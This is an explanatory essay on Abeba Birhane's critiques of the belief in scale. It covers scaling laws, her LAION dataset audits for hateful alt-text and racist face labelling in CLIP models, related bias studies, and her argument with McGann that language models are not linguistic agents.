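# Abeba Birhane on scale and claims about AI capability

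## The belief in scale and what Birhane disputes

Abeba Birhane is a cognitive scientist who studies the data behind artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the claims that companies and researchers make about them. She founded and leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and sits on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that interviewed her before the 2026 India AI Impact Summit. Much of her work consists of audits, in which she and her co-authors sample a large public dataset that developers use to train AI models and report what it contains.

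Birhane came to this by accident. Cognitive science had no department of its own where she studied, so she ended up in a computer science lab full of people working on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from examples. In the Associated Press interview *AI industry is influencing the world*, she recalled that they were doing "so much amazing stuff" but that nobody was paying attention to the data.

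The field did pay attention to size, meaning more data, larger models and more computing power. Birhane and her co-authors disparagingly call the belief behind this "scale is all you need". The slogan covers two independent claims. The first is that a large enough dataset doesn't need cleaning, because its faults average out. The second is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn by predicting text, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions. The claim is that with enough text and size, they will come to understand language, or approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

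Birhane rejects the claims that faults average out in larger datasets and that models understand, but on different grounds. The first can largely be tested by counting faults in a small dataset and a large one, as her audits of the LAION image collections do, and then comparing the models trained on each. She argues against the second as a cognitive scientist, because whether a model understands anything depends partly on what understanding is.

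### What a scaling law predicts

Both claims borrow their authority from the same kind of graph. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts how a model's error falls as data, computing power or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) grow. A common form is

error = a · x^(−c) + e

Here x is the quantity that grows, a sets the height of the curve, c sets how steeply it falls, and e is the floor that the error stays above however large x gets. Suppose a = 2, c = 0.5 and e = 0.05, and x is the number of training examples. The error is 25% with 100 examples, 15% with 400, 10% with 1,600 and 7% with 10,000. Every fourfold increase in examples halves the gap between the error and the 5% floor.

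The scaling law for data goes back to a team at the Chinese company Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, shuffled training sets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and divided each into subsets, each roughly twice the size of the one before. They then searched for the best model for each subset. The work used about 50 years of processor time. Error fell along a power law in every domain, but far more slowly than theory predicted. The exponent c should have been 0.5 or 1, but most measured values were between 0.07 and 0.35, with language models the lowest. Better model designs reduced error but did not make it fall faster as the data grew.

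Hestness and colleagues at Baidu summarized their results in a sketch with three phases: the model first has too little data to do better than guess, then its error declines steadily over a long stretch, and finally the error levels off. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues repeatedly came across this sketch when they tried to find out which "dataset scaling law" other researchers meant. Their paper *Into the LAION's Den* (2023) calls it a cartoon and criticizes such laws as vaguely defined. That is a little unfair to the Baidu team, who used the word "cartoon" themselves and had measured the declining part of the curve. The vagueness lies more in how later researchers invoked the sketch.

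Two details of the original study support Birhane's argument. First, the Baidu team expected mislabelled examples to contribute to the error floor, as noise that scale cannot remove, though they had seen the floor only in toy problems. Second, they shuffled their data so that each piece would resemble the whole, so their law describes what happens when one adds more data of the same kind. When a dataset grows because someone scraped more of the web or loosened a filter, the new data may be of a different kind.

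The best-known scaling laws for language came three years later, mostly from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They measured loss, a penalty that grows when the model gives a low probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The gains were small but very regular, which makes the law useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most new computing power into model size. For ten times the computing power, they recommended a model about five times larger and not quite twice the data. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" rule of roughly 20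 word fragments per parameter moved the balance back towards data. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that nobody has a settled explanation of why the curve takes this shape.

A scaling law predicts average error on a given test well, but it does not predict who bears the errors. Suppose 95% of the people in a test belong to one group, for whom a system errs 2% of the time, and 5% belong to another, for whom it errs 30% of the time. The average error is 3.4%. Now suppose a larger model lowers the majority's rate to 1% but raises the minority's to 32%. The average still falls, to about 2.6%. The formula doesn't imply that this will happen, but it wouldn't reveal it if it did.

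The formula also doesn't measure what else a model learns in training. A model that gets better at predicting web text gets better at predicting all of it, including the abusive text.

It is harder to conclude that scale will produce general intelligence. Kaplan and colleagues offer a reason to take the idea seriously. Most reasoning tasks can be put into words, so a model that predicts words well enough might have to learn to reason. They also found that gains on their own test text carried over to books and Wikipedia, though predictions there were worse by a roughly constant amount. But that result is also about predicting text. Claiming that the models understand requires a further argument, which today's advocates of scaling try to supply with results on other tasks.

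### The experiment behind "scale beats noise"

The narrower claim, that a large enough dataset makes up for wrong or low-quality examples, comes from Jia, Yang and colleagues' 2021 paper *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*. At Google, they trained a model called ALIGN on 1.8 billion images paired with their alt-text, the short description that a web page attaches to an image.

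ALIGN works much like CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model. Both contain one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training makes the two lists more similar when the picture and text belong together and less similar when they do not. The trained model can score how well any text matches any image. It can classify a photograph by scoring it against "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and choosing the text with the highest score. Developers also use CLIP's scores to discard image-text pairs that do not seem to match.

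The two models differ mainly in their data. OpenAI started from a list of common visual concepts drawn from Wikipedia. The Google team used alt-text with little filtering. They removed only pornographic and very small images, and text that was too short, too long or attached to too many images to be descriptive, such as "1920x1080". They described this as trading quality for scale.

To test whether more data could make up for the noise, they trained one model design on four datasets. One was Conceptual Captions, a cleaned collection of about 3 million pairs. The others were random samples of 3, 6 and 12 million pairs from the noisy ALIGN data. The scores are the percentage of cases in which the model's top match was correct.

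| Training data | Finding the caption for a picture | Finding the picture for a caption | Matching a picture to others of its kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 3 million | 18.9 | 15.5 | 48.7 |
| Noisy, 3 million | 8.1 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| Noisy, 6 million | 15.8 | 11.9 | 47.9 |
| Noisy, 12 million | 23.8 | 17.5 | 51.4 |

At equal size, the clean data scored higher, with more than twice the noisy data's score on captions. When the noisy dataset was four times as large as the clean one, it scored higher on all three tests. This result was meaningful and understandably persuaded people, because noisy pairs cost almost nothing to collect and clean ones cost a good deal.

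The experiment shows that more data can make up for noise. But Jia and colleagues did not train on 12 million clean pairs, so it does not show how much better a clean dataset of that size would have been. The gains also shrank as the dataset grew. Going from a tenth of the full ALIGN data to all of it, from about 180 million pairs to 1.8 billion, raised the caption score only from 52.0 to 55.4.

In 2023, Birhane and colleagues pointed out that Google had kept the dataset closed, so outsiders could not examine the "noise", and that nobody had replicated the experiment or run a similar one to check whether the fourfold ratio held. These are fair objections to how much weight a whole field should put on one small table, though they give no reason to think the table is wrong. Their deeper objection is that all three tests in the comparison measure accuracy. A model could improve on every test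 while learning to attach insults to pictures of particular people, and the scores would not show it.

"Noise" in a dataset can mean random errors or a prejudice repeated across many examples. If one caption in ten is scrambled at random, the errors largely cancel out, and more data helps. If captions of one group of people keep carrying the same slur, more data of that sort strengthens the association the model learns. Speaking to the Associated Press, Birhane described the belief she opposes as the idea that everything in a dataset "should kind of even out". That is roughly right for random mistakes, but there is no reason to expect it for a prejudice that many web pages share. Jia and colleagues claimed less than some of their readers did. They warned that harmful alt-text could reinforce harm, and asked for further analysis before anyone used the model in practice.

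### What influential papers prize

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) tried to find out whether the researchers who built on such results had overlooked these questions or whether the field did not reward asking them. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. In each of more than 3,500 sentences, they marked every quality that was treated as desirable. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, and added new values as they found them.

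Performance came up in 96% of the papers, ability to generalise in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. About 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need the work might serve, and 98% mentioned no possible negative effect.

This study's evidence on scale is less direct than Birhane's later summary suggests. *Into the LAION's Den* cites it as having found "scaling up" among the field's most sought-after values, but scaling up is not one of the six values the study names as most common. The stronger evidence is in what the papers meant by efficiency. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources. Many offered efficiency as a way to run larger models or larger datasets on the same machines, and none presented evidence that it could help researchers with little money or reduce the use of hardware and data.

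Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of their sentence-level decisions, but their agreement on which values a given paper expressed was only moderate after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect). They agreed much better on the ranking of values across the whole set, and borderline cases could not explain a gap between 96% and zero. Interpretation is the harder problem, because a ten-page paper on optimisation that never mentions justice shows what its authors thought reviewers wanted to read, which is not quite the same as what they care about. Birhane and colleagues would accept most of this, since they are studying what the community rewards. The sample also stops in 2019, before the current generation of language models and before NeurIPS began to require statements on broader impact.

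### Who can afford scale

Birhane's third objection is that scale concentrates power among those who can pay for it, and the same study supplied the numbers. Between 2008/09 and 2018/19, the share of these highly cited papers with an author at a big technology company rose from 13% to 47%. The share with either an author at such a company or funding from one rose from 21% to 66%. Most of the papers still had university authors, but four in five of those papers came from institutions in the world's top 50.

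The argument is that if the field measures success by performance, and performance comes from size, then success goes to whoever owns the most computers and data. ALIGN's training run used 1,024 of Google's specialised processor cores, which few university labs could have matched. Efficiency gains do not close the gap, because the largest players use them to scale up further. The work of checking falls to people with far fewer resources. Birhane and colleagues note that it takes less effort to assemble a giant web dataset than to investigate one. Downloading the larger of the two LAION datasets they audited takes 6.2 terabytes of storage, and they lacked the resources to examine the images in full.

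The figures show that large companies are present in the most cited research, but not that those companies made the field value scale. Researchers who already valued scale may have gone where the computers were. Birhane and colleagues say only that the pattern is "consistent with" values that centralise power, and leave the causal claims to others. The history of LAION also complicates the objection to scale. Its makers set out to give everyone an open version of the data that OpenAI had not released, which required scale and made Birhane's audits possible. She and her co-authors acknowledge this and call open datasets an important first step, but they also want public bodies and funders to provide computing power for independent auditors.

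Birhane told the Associated Press that she had "zero confidence" the industry would adopt her recommendations without enforceable regulation. In the AI Now Institute interview, she urged governments to demand empirical evidence for claimed benefits and to support small, community-based projects.

The objection about power does not depend on the other two. If size averaged out every fault in the data, and larger models understood what they read, a handful of firms would control something far more valuable than Birhane thinks they have, and who can afford it would matter more.

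## Whether larger datasets dilute hate and bias

Outside auditors can examine the LAION datasets, unlike the data behind ALIGN. LAION-400M holds about 400 million pairs of images and alt text, and LAION-2B-en holds about 2.32 billion, all drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If size diluted hateful text, such text should make up a smaller share of the larger dataset, or at least not a larger one.

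### Counting hateful alt-texts

For *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane and colleagues sampled 3.2 million alt-texts from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en. They ran the samples through pysentimiento, an open-source classifier that scores each text from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Their Hate Content Rate is the percentage of texts that score above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 on any of the three scores, the rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en.

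The abstract describes this as a rise of nearly 12%, which is a cautious estimate of the relative increase. The rates come from samples, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.292% to 0.304% for the smaller dataset and 0.341% to 0.347% for the larger. The 12% figure compares the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second, (0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304. The central estimates differ by about 15%. In absolute terms, the rate rose from about 30 flagged texts per 10,000 to about 34.

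Small rates add up in a dataset this large. At LAION-400M's rate, 2.32 billion pairs would include about 6.9 million flagged texts. At the rate the audit measured, they include about 8.0 million, so anyone who had audited only the smaller dataset and extrapolated would have missed about a million. (The paper puts the range at 7.9 to 8.6 million, but its own upper rate gives only about 8.05 million.)

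Random sampling error cannot explain the difference. The larger dataset had a higher rate at every threshold, and its files had a higher average rate than the smaller dataset's files on all three scores. This is good evidence that increasing the dataset's size did not dilute hateful text in this case.

The comparison is much weaker evidence that size caused the rise. It covers only two datasets, however many captions are sampled, and LAION built them differently. For LAION-400M, it dropped every image-text pair with a CLIP score below 0.30, explaining that 0.28 or 0.29 "also seemed okay in many cases" but that it preferred to be conservative. For the larger dataset, it lowered the cut-off to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues suggest that this change is one possible explanation for the rise, and that another is that LAION may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl.

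Both explanations concern which data went in. A defender of scale could fairly say that a dataset of 2.32 billion pairs chosen by the old rules might have had the old rate. But those rules would have yielded fewer pairs, so people who want billions have to get the rest some other way. The audit's result may therefore be typical of how datasets grow in practice, even if it doesn't follow from size alone.

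Classifier errors add to the uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, a headline-like caption claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed American jobs scored 0.902 for hate, compared with 0.967 for a violent pornographic caption. The classifier flagged only three texts in a thousand, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would account for a third of them. False alarms would create a difference between the datasets only if the larger one held a higher proportion of text that the classifier misclassifies, but nobody has ruled that out. Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how pysentimiento handles different varieties of English, and they cite earlier work in which hate-speech classifiers flagged tweets in African-American English far more often than other tweets.

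The audit's most practical finding, which has little to do with scale, is that filtering out unsafe images would leave most of the hateful text in place. LAION supplied a score for how likely each image is to be unsafe, and recommended discarding images above 0.5. About 6% of those images had hateful alt-text, against 0.24% of the rest, but they are so few that discarding them would remove only about a third of the hateful text. The remaining text includes descriptions of sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive pictures, and a filter that looks only at images can't catch these descriptions.

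### How the models label faces

A rise from 30 to 34 flagged texts in 10,000 does not measure what a model learns from them, so Birhane and her co-authors adapted a test that OpenAI had run on CLIP. They used portraits of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects consented, were paid, and chose their own race and gender from a short list. Everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and has a neutral expression. A model matches each portrait to one of eight texts of the form "a photo of a criminal". Seven of the labels come from OpenAI's test and are offensive when applied to these portraits: animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. The auditors added "human being". Each portrait always receives one of the eight labels, even if that label scores only slightly higher than the next.

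Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, first ran this test on a single large model design, ViT-L-14 (428 million parameters), comparing a version trained on LAION-400M with one trained on LAION-2B-en. With the larger dataset, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, rose from 73.9% to 75.4%. The share of portraits labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%, and the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14.0% to 77.4%.

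That example shows that a model's accuracy score can improve while its labels for people get much worse. It does not establish a trade-off, because one pair of models cannot show that both changes had the same cause. The preprint describes the change for Black men as both a quintupling and a near tripling. The quintupling refers to how often "criminal" was the top label, and the near tripling refers to the average probability the model gave that label, which rose from 0.22 to 0.65.

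A year later, in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 14 CLIP checkpoints (saved versions of trained models). Only three of the designs they tested had been trained on both datasets: ViT-L-14 and the smaller ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32, which have about 150 million parameters each. The table gives the percentage of men each model labelled "criminal", first when trained on LAION-400M and then when trained on LAION-2B-en.

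| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (small) | 89 → 49 | 84 → 38 | 63 → 27 | 42 → 10 |
| ViT-B-32 (small) | 99 → 80 | 98 → 51 | 89 → 33 | 89 → 10 |
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 12 → 77 | 2 → 71 | 8 → 61 | 0 → 29 |

In the large model, the label became more common by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. These increases appear in the abstract as 65% and 69%, though the rate for Black men rose sixfold. That rate starts at 12% here and 14% in the preprint, probably because the later paper averages two checkpoints from the end of the same training run. In both small models, the label became less common for every group of men. The abstract's figures for the small models, falls of 20% and 47%, are for ViT-B-32 alone.

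The result reversed in two of the three designs. A single large design cannot show that large models in general behave the same way, even if its result arguably matters most because developers prefer larger models. The training runs also differed in more than their data. Birhane and colleagues name batch size and the number of passes through the data among the factors they could not control.

In the large model, "criminal" mainly replaced "suspicious person" as a label for Black and Latino men. For Black men, "criminal" gained 63 points in the final checkpoints while "suspicious person" lost 65, and "human being" hardly changed. The shift was similar for Latino men. The model trained on less data already gave nearly all of these men an insulting label, though a slightly milder one. The fall in "human being" that the preprint reported came from women, above all white women, for whom that label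 lost 56 points. For Asian men it gained 50. "Criminal" is a worse label than "suspicious person", but the two are so close in meaning that a rise in one is a shaky measure of how much racism a model has absorbed.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could trivially flip their results by choosing other labels, replacing "human being" with a synonym, rewording the sentence or picking different models. Their point is that they made the most standard choices available and still found it hard to avoid harmful results. Elsewhere they omit this caution. They put the heading "Scaling increases criminal prediction" directly above a sentence reporting that the label became a third less common in the small models. In their conclusion, they state without qualification that the misclassification of Black and Latino men gets worse with dataset size.

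A more durable result is that Black men received the label "criminal" more often than white men in all six models in the table. Moving to the larger dataset did not remove this gap in any of the three designs, and it widened the gap in two. In one of those two, ViT-B-32, the label became rarer for everyone, but its rate fell by 56 points for white men and only 20 for Black men.

### Changing the size and nothing else

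The LAION comparison lacked a larger dataset of the same kind, which Google DeepMind built. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion from them, changing the size but not the mix. They trained every model on 100 billion examples in total, repeating the pairs in the smaller sets many times.

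Bias barely changed with more data. The models chose "male" over "female" for random ImageNet pictures about 85% of the time, whether they had trained on 1 billion pairs or 100 billion. They also still linked men and women to different occupations, in choices such as nurse or doctor and secretary or manager. From 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, the gaps in accuracy between richer and poorer households and between world regions narrowed by only 0.3 to 1.2 points in five of six comparisons, and grew in the sixth.

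In this study, the best available test of dilution, a hundredfold increase in data of the same kind left gender bias about the same, as one would expect of a prejudice found on many web pages. The result counts against dilution and also against the idea that size by itself makes bias worse. The study has limits as a reply to Birhane, though. Wang and colleagues removed harmful images before training, tested associations with gender but not race, and could not release the data, so nobody outside Google can measure its Hate Content Rate.

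Wang and colleagues did find a benefit of scale in an area that Birhane's audits did not examine. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on the usual Western-centred tests. But with the same computing power, a model's accuracy at guessing where in the world a household item was photographed rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Performance also improved more for languages that are rare online, such as Telugu, than for common ones. They attribute the cultural gains partly to the larger dataset having enough examples of rare concepts for a model to learn them.

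The same mechanism could apply to prejudices. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested 43 CLIP models for people's snap judgements about faces. The more widely a society shared a judgement, the more strongly the models reproduced it. Judgements about things no photograph can show, such as whether someone is trustworthy, appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset. If the mechanism does apply to prejudices, a crude association like "doctor" with men may already be fully learned at a billion pairs, while subtler ones are still being learned. That would reconcile the two studies, but nobody has tested it on random samples of one dataset, as Wang and colleagues did for gender.

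### The mix of data and the trouble with filters

If size matters less than what is in the data, a model's biases should be traceable to particular patterns in its captions. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, did this for nearly all of the smaller dataset. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of about 200 million detected people, then looked at images whose alt-text contained any of 63 crime-related words. Men appeared in these images 57% more often than their share of the dataset would predict, Black people 51% more often and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often. White people appeared 22% less often.

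The race labels are rough, since the classifier agreed with human annotators only moderately, about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Still, the pattern is large, and it existed before LAION scaled up. ViT-L-14 rarely classified Black men as criminals after training on this dataset, so Birhane's test evidently missed an association that the data already contained.

Girrbach and colleagues then compared the data with the models. They counted how often each of more than 2,000 words for social roles appeared with pictures of women or of men. A straight line fitted to those counts predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The result for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of non-white people. They also report that Al Sahili and colleagues (2025) found stronger gender and racial skew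 in models trained on the larger LAION dataset, and took this as a sign that the composition of the data matters more than its scale.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a survey of existing models, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They measured how closely 131 CLIP models associated various groups with pleasant or unpleasant words and images. The choice of dataset predicted the strength of these associations, but neither the number of training pairs nor the number of parameters had a significant effect. They note that an earlier study of nine models had found less bias with more data, so the small samples in this field have misled both people who think larger datasets reduce bias and people who think they increase it.

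Choosing data more carefully, the obvious remedy, usually means choosing whatever raises test scores. Ghate and colleagues found the most bias in models trained on DFN, a family of datasets that a neural network selects for quality. Its coefficient was 0.61, measured against a small reference dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with "person". The coefficients for the other large web datasets were between 0.31 and 0.40, so the warning about filtering rests mainly on DFN.

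DFN did better in another study. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models for shortcuts, such as guessing hair colour from gender or a type of car from the scenery behind it, and scored each model by its accuracy on the group it handled worst. Models trained on DFN's largest dataset, which has 5 billion pairs, had the best average of any dataset on the hair test and the second best on the car test. The two studies are compatible because a model can correctly recognise that a man is blond and still place some groups closer to unpleasant words. A filter that selects for accurate captions helps only with recognition.

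This study is also the most favourable to scale. Models with more training data tended to do better on the worst-off group, with a rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect match in order) of 0.57 on the hair test and 0.41 on the car test. Larger models did not do reliably better. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the worst-off group in the car test. Models trained on the two datasets that Birhane audited, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, had similar averages, at 79% and 76% on the hair test and 60% and 62% on the car test, but individual models varied widely.

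The study attributes gains of up to 25 points to curation, based on a comparison of one curated dataset with one uncurated dataset of similar size. Of the available pairs, this one is the most favorable to curation. Two other curated datasets averaged below 50% on the same car test, worse than either LAION collection. The models behind each average also differed in design as well as in data.

Filters can also remove data representing the people they ought to protect. When Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select 5 billion well-matched English image-text pairs, the model trained on them did better on Western-centred tests but worse on cultural diversity and fairness than one trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size. Changing the proportions of the data directly worked better. When they raised seven under-represented languages to 1% of the data each, performance improved markedly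 in those languages and fell slightly in the common ones.

Birhane and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, warning that careless filtering can erase marginalised languages and identities. They want dataset makers to publish the raw scores from several detectors, for text as well as images, rather than apply one stricter cut-off for everyone. Someone building a model for children's stories could then set a different limit from someone generating stock photographs. LAION-2B-en already includes a similarity score and an image-safety score for its image-text pairs, so a hate score for the text could be added as another column.

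## Whether language can be learned from text data alone

Better filters and a fairer mix of data could fix much of what Birhane found in the LAION datasets, but they would not answer her objection to the claim that language models understand language. That objection would apply even to a model trained on every sentence ever written, with all the slurs removed.

She makes it with Marek McGann, a psychologist at Mary Immaculate College in Limerick. The argument of Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, runs roughly as follows:

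1. Anyone who says that a language model understands language makes two assumptions. Language completeness is the assumption that a language is a finished, stable thing that a model can reproduce. Data completeness is the assumption that a dataset can hold everything essential to it.
2. Both are false, because language is something people do together. It is never finished, and no record of it is complete.
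3. Doing it takes a body, participation with others, and something at stake.
4. Language models have none of these.
5. So they are not linguistic agents, and more text will not make them so.

The second step comes from enactive cognitive science, the view that minds and language arise from living bodies acting in the world with others. Two strangers at a job interview share an activity before either speaks, and it limits what each can sensibly say. Each remark responds to the other person or invites a response, and settling one uncertainty opens another. A transcript records the words but loses most of the interaction around them. Birhane and McGann compare language to a river and argue that a sample of its water, however large, is not the river.

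Birhane and McGann argue that the simplest case of language looks more like a parent playing with a baby who cannot talk yet, or a person with a pet, than like text. Such exchanges are crude, but they already involve bodies, partners and stakes. A defender of scale might reply that developers can start with text as the simple case and add these later. On Birhane and McGann's view, text is the wrong place to start, and using more of it does not change that.

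In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), Birhane had made a similar argument about software that sorts people and predicts their behaviour. She held that human behaviour is too ambiguous, changeable and dependent on context to predict precisely, even in principle. She accused the field of confusing its models with the reality they represent, and her paper with McGann ends with the same criticism.

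### A body, a partner and something to lose

Children learn words through physical games with their caregivers, and at first the words are a minor part of these games. Adults still rely on shared experience when words fail. Birhane and McGann argue that a model has nothing outside its text to rely on, and they use video games to illustrate the consequence.

Birhane and McGann compare language models to games such as Minecraft, which generate new ground whenever the player walks towards the edge of the world. A language model likewise always produces more text. When the player walks right up to an object in such a game, its surface blurs because there is no more detail to see. Birhane and McGann compare this blur to the vague or invented answers users get when they press for specifics in a difficult subject. Ground the player has already visited can also vanish. Similarly, when a user returns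 to an earlier question after clarifying it, the model generates a new answer instead of refining the old one.

Birhane and McGann's main example of participation is the request for clarification. They cite a study by Dingemanse and colleagues, who found that people make one about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation. To ask at the right moment, a person has to notice that the conversation is going wrong and have some idea of where it was heading. Birhane and McGann think a model does neither. They compare it to clay, which isn't a collaborator even though the sculptor finds out what shapes it will hold.

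Precariousness, in the enactive sense, begins with the body, which has to keep acting or it falls apart. Conversations are also precarious, since people can lose standing, work or friends through what they say. ChatGPT risks nothing when it produces text. Birhane and McGann use the example of algospeak, the words that social media users coin to avoid automatic moderation when they discuss subjects such as death, sex or mental health. Birhane and McGann focus on the motive, which is that people cared enough about keeping these conversations to change their language. Others understood the new words because they shared the experience behind them. Birhane and McGann concede that a model might swap words if prompted, but they doubt that it would do so unprompted to keep a conversation going.

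They conclude only that models "in their present form" lack agency. They allow that someone may one day build artificial linguistic agents, and they call today's models "an extraordinary engineering achievement". In places they claim more, for instance that people cannot use language models to navigate or understand the real world. That does not follow from a lack of agency, since people find their way with printed maps, which have no body and nothing at stake.

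### Replies from philosophy and linguistics

In *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a short comment on his website, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes objects to the first step, writing that he knows of no one who would call the models complete in either sense. He also denies that they are "computational" in the way he takes the paper to mean, which would require something like a complete set of rules. Birhane and McGann do say that the assumptions are implicit, so their argument does not fail just because nobody defends those assumptions openly. But an enthusiast needs only the weaker assumption that text preserves enough of a language for a model to learn it. The river comparison does not refute that, because a sample of water can reveal a good deal about a river. The argument then depends mostly on the third and fourth steps.

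Ladyman and Nefdt point out in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that every scientific model leaves things out. A Newtonian model of Mercury's orbit treats the planet as a point and ignores its magnetic field, but it is still accepted as a model of Mercury. A model also doesn't have to reveal causes. People built precise thermometers decades before they had a successful theory of temperature.

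Ladyman and Nefdt conclude that language models are good models of some aspects of language. Their evidence includes an early experiment in which a neural network predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time, and 82% of the time when as many as four distracting items separated the subject from the verb. They also note that developers tune models with human feedback and connect them to online tools, so text is no longer the only influence on what a model produces.

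Birhane and McGann could accept nearly all of this, since a model of language need not be a speaker, just as a model of the solar system exerts no gravity. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) argue that language models can show how someone could possibly learn a language, without showing how people actually do it. They cite the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train models on at most 100 million words, which is more than a child needs to acquire a native language by about 13. The models matched Llama 2, which learned from trillions of words, on measures such as grammar, though many of the best ones went over their data hundreds or thousands of times. So models do seem able to learn grammar from text alone, without a web-sized collection, but Birhane and McGann don't consider grammar the important part of language.

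Other critics reject language models for the opposite reason. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) hold that language is a computational system inside the mind, which builds hierarchical structures and needs very little input to grow. Speech and text are only its outward products. Birhane and McGann instead see language as something that happens between people. Both camps think language models lack something essential, but they cannot both be right about what it is, so their agreement supports that conclusion less than it seems to.

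The paper's comparison with aircraft can also be used against it. Birhane and McGann write that a language model reveals no more about human language than an Airbus does about the flight of hummingbirds. Even if that is true, an Airbus does fly, so if language is like flight, a machine could achieve it by quite different means. To answer this objection, they need language to be more like promising, where it matters who is doing it. A machine that prints "I promise" has promised nothing if nobody can hold it to its word. This argument works well for promises and apologies, but much less well for explaining a tax form.

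They also rule out fluent text as evidence of linguistic agency, so no test score or result in mathematics or science could count against their claim. This is fair for a claim about what language is, but it also means the claim gives no reason to expect the next model to fail at any particular task.

Shanahan (2024) takes a less absolute view in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, asking when it is appropriate to use a word like "belief" of a machine. A simple chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full of water and change its answer accordingly. A system that reads web pages or runs code comes closer, and one with a camera and a robot body could do it. The word fits better at each step. Embodiment and perhaps participation can also come in degrees, and developers are already adding them. Precariousness is harder to add, since a robot that checks the pot still has nothing to lose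 if it is wrong.

### Asking for clarification

Birhane and McGann also make some predictions about how language models behave, and later studies provide evidence on most of them. For example, they asked readers how often a language model had asked for clarification, and expected the answer to be "hardly ever".

Models in 2026 still mostly don't ask for clarification when a request is vague. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took 250 complete requests to a commercial assistant and made vaguer versions of each. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points", with a stated focus, would become "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in 2% to 11% of the vague cases, and four open models did so in under 4%. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

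Zhang and colleagues then tried to change the behaviour of one open model, Qwen3.5-27B. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model answered with a question.

| Version of the model | Goal unclear | Goal and details unclear | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| With a prompt encouraging questions | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| With extra training on when and what to ask | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

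The prompt made the model ask questions more or less indiscriminately, while the training taught it to ask only when something was missing. The trained model still has no body and nothing at stake, so lacking these cannot be what kept it from asking before. Zhang and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to ask to the later stages of training, which reward direct answers. However, their simulated user answered every relevant question cooperatively, which real people don't.

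There is some evidence that models can detect ambiguity in a question but still answer without asking for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, over half of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether the questions were ambiguous, most models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked only to answer, even the best model asked for clarification only about 5% of the time. Many of the models also labelled clear questions ambiguous, so the 60–80% figure is less impressive than it sounds.

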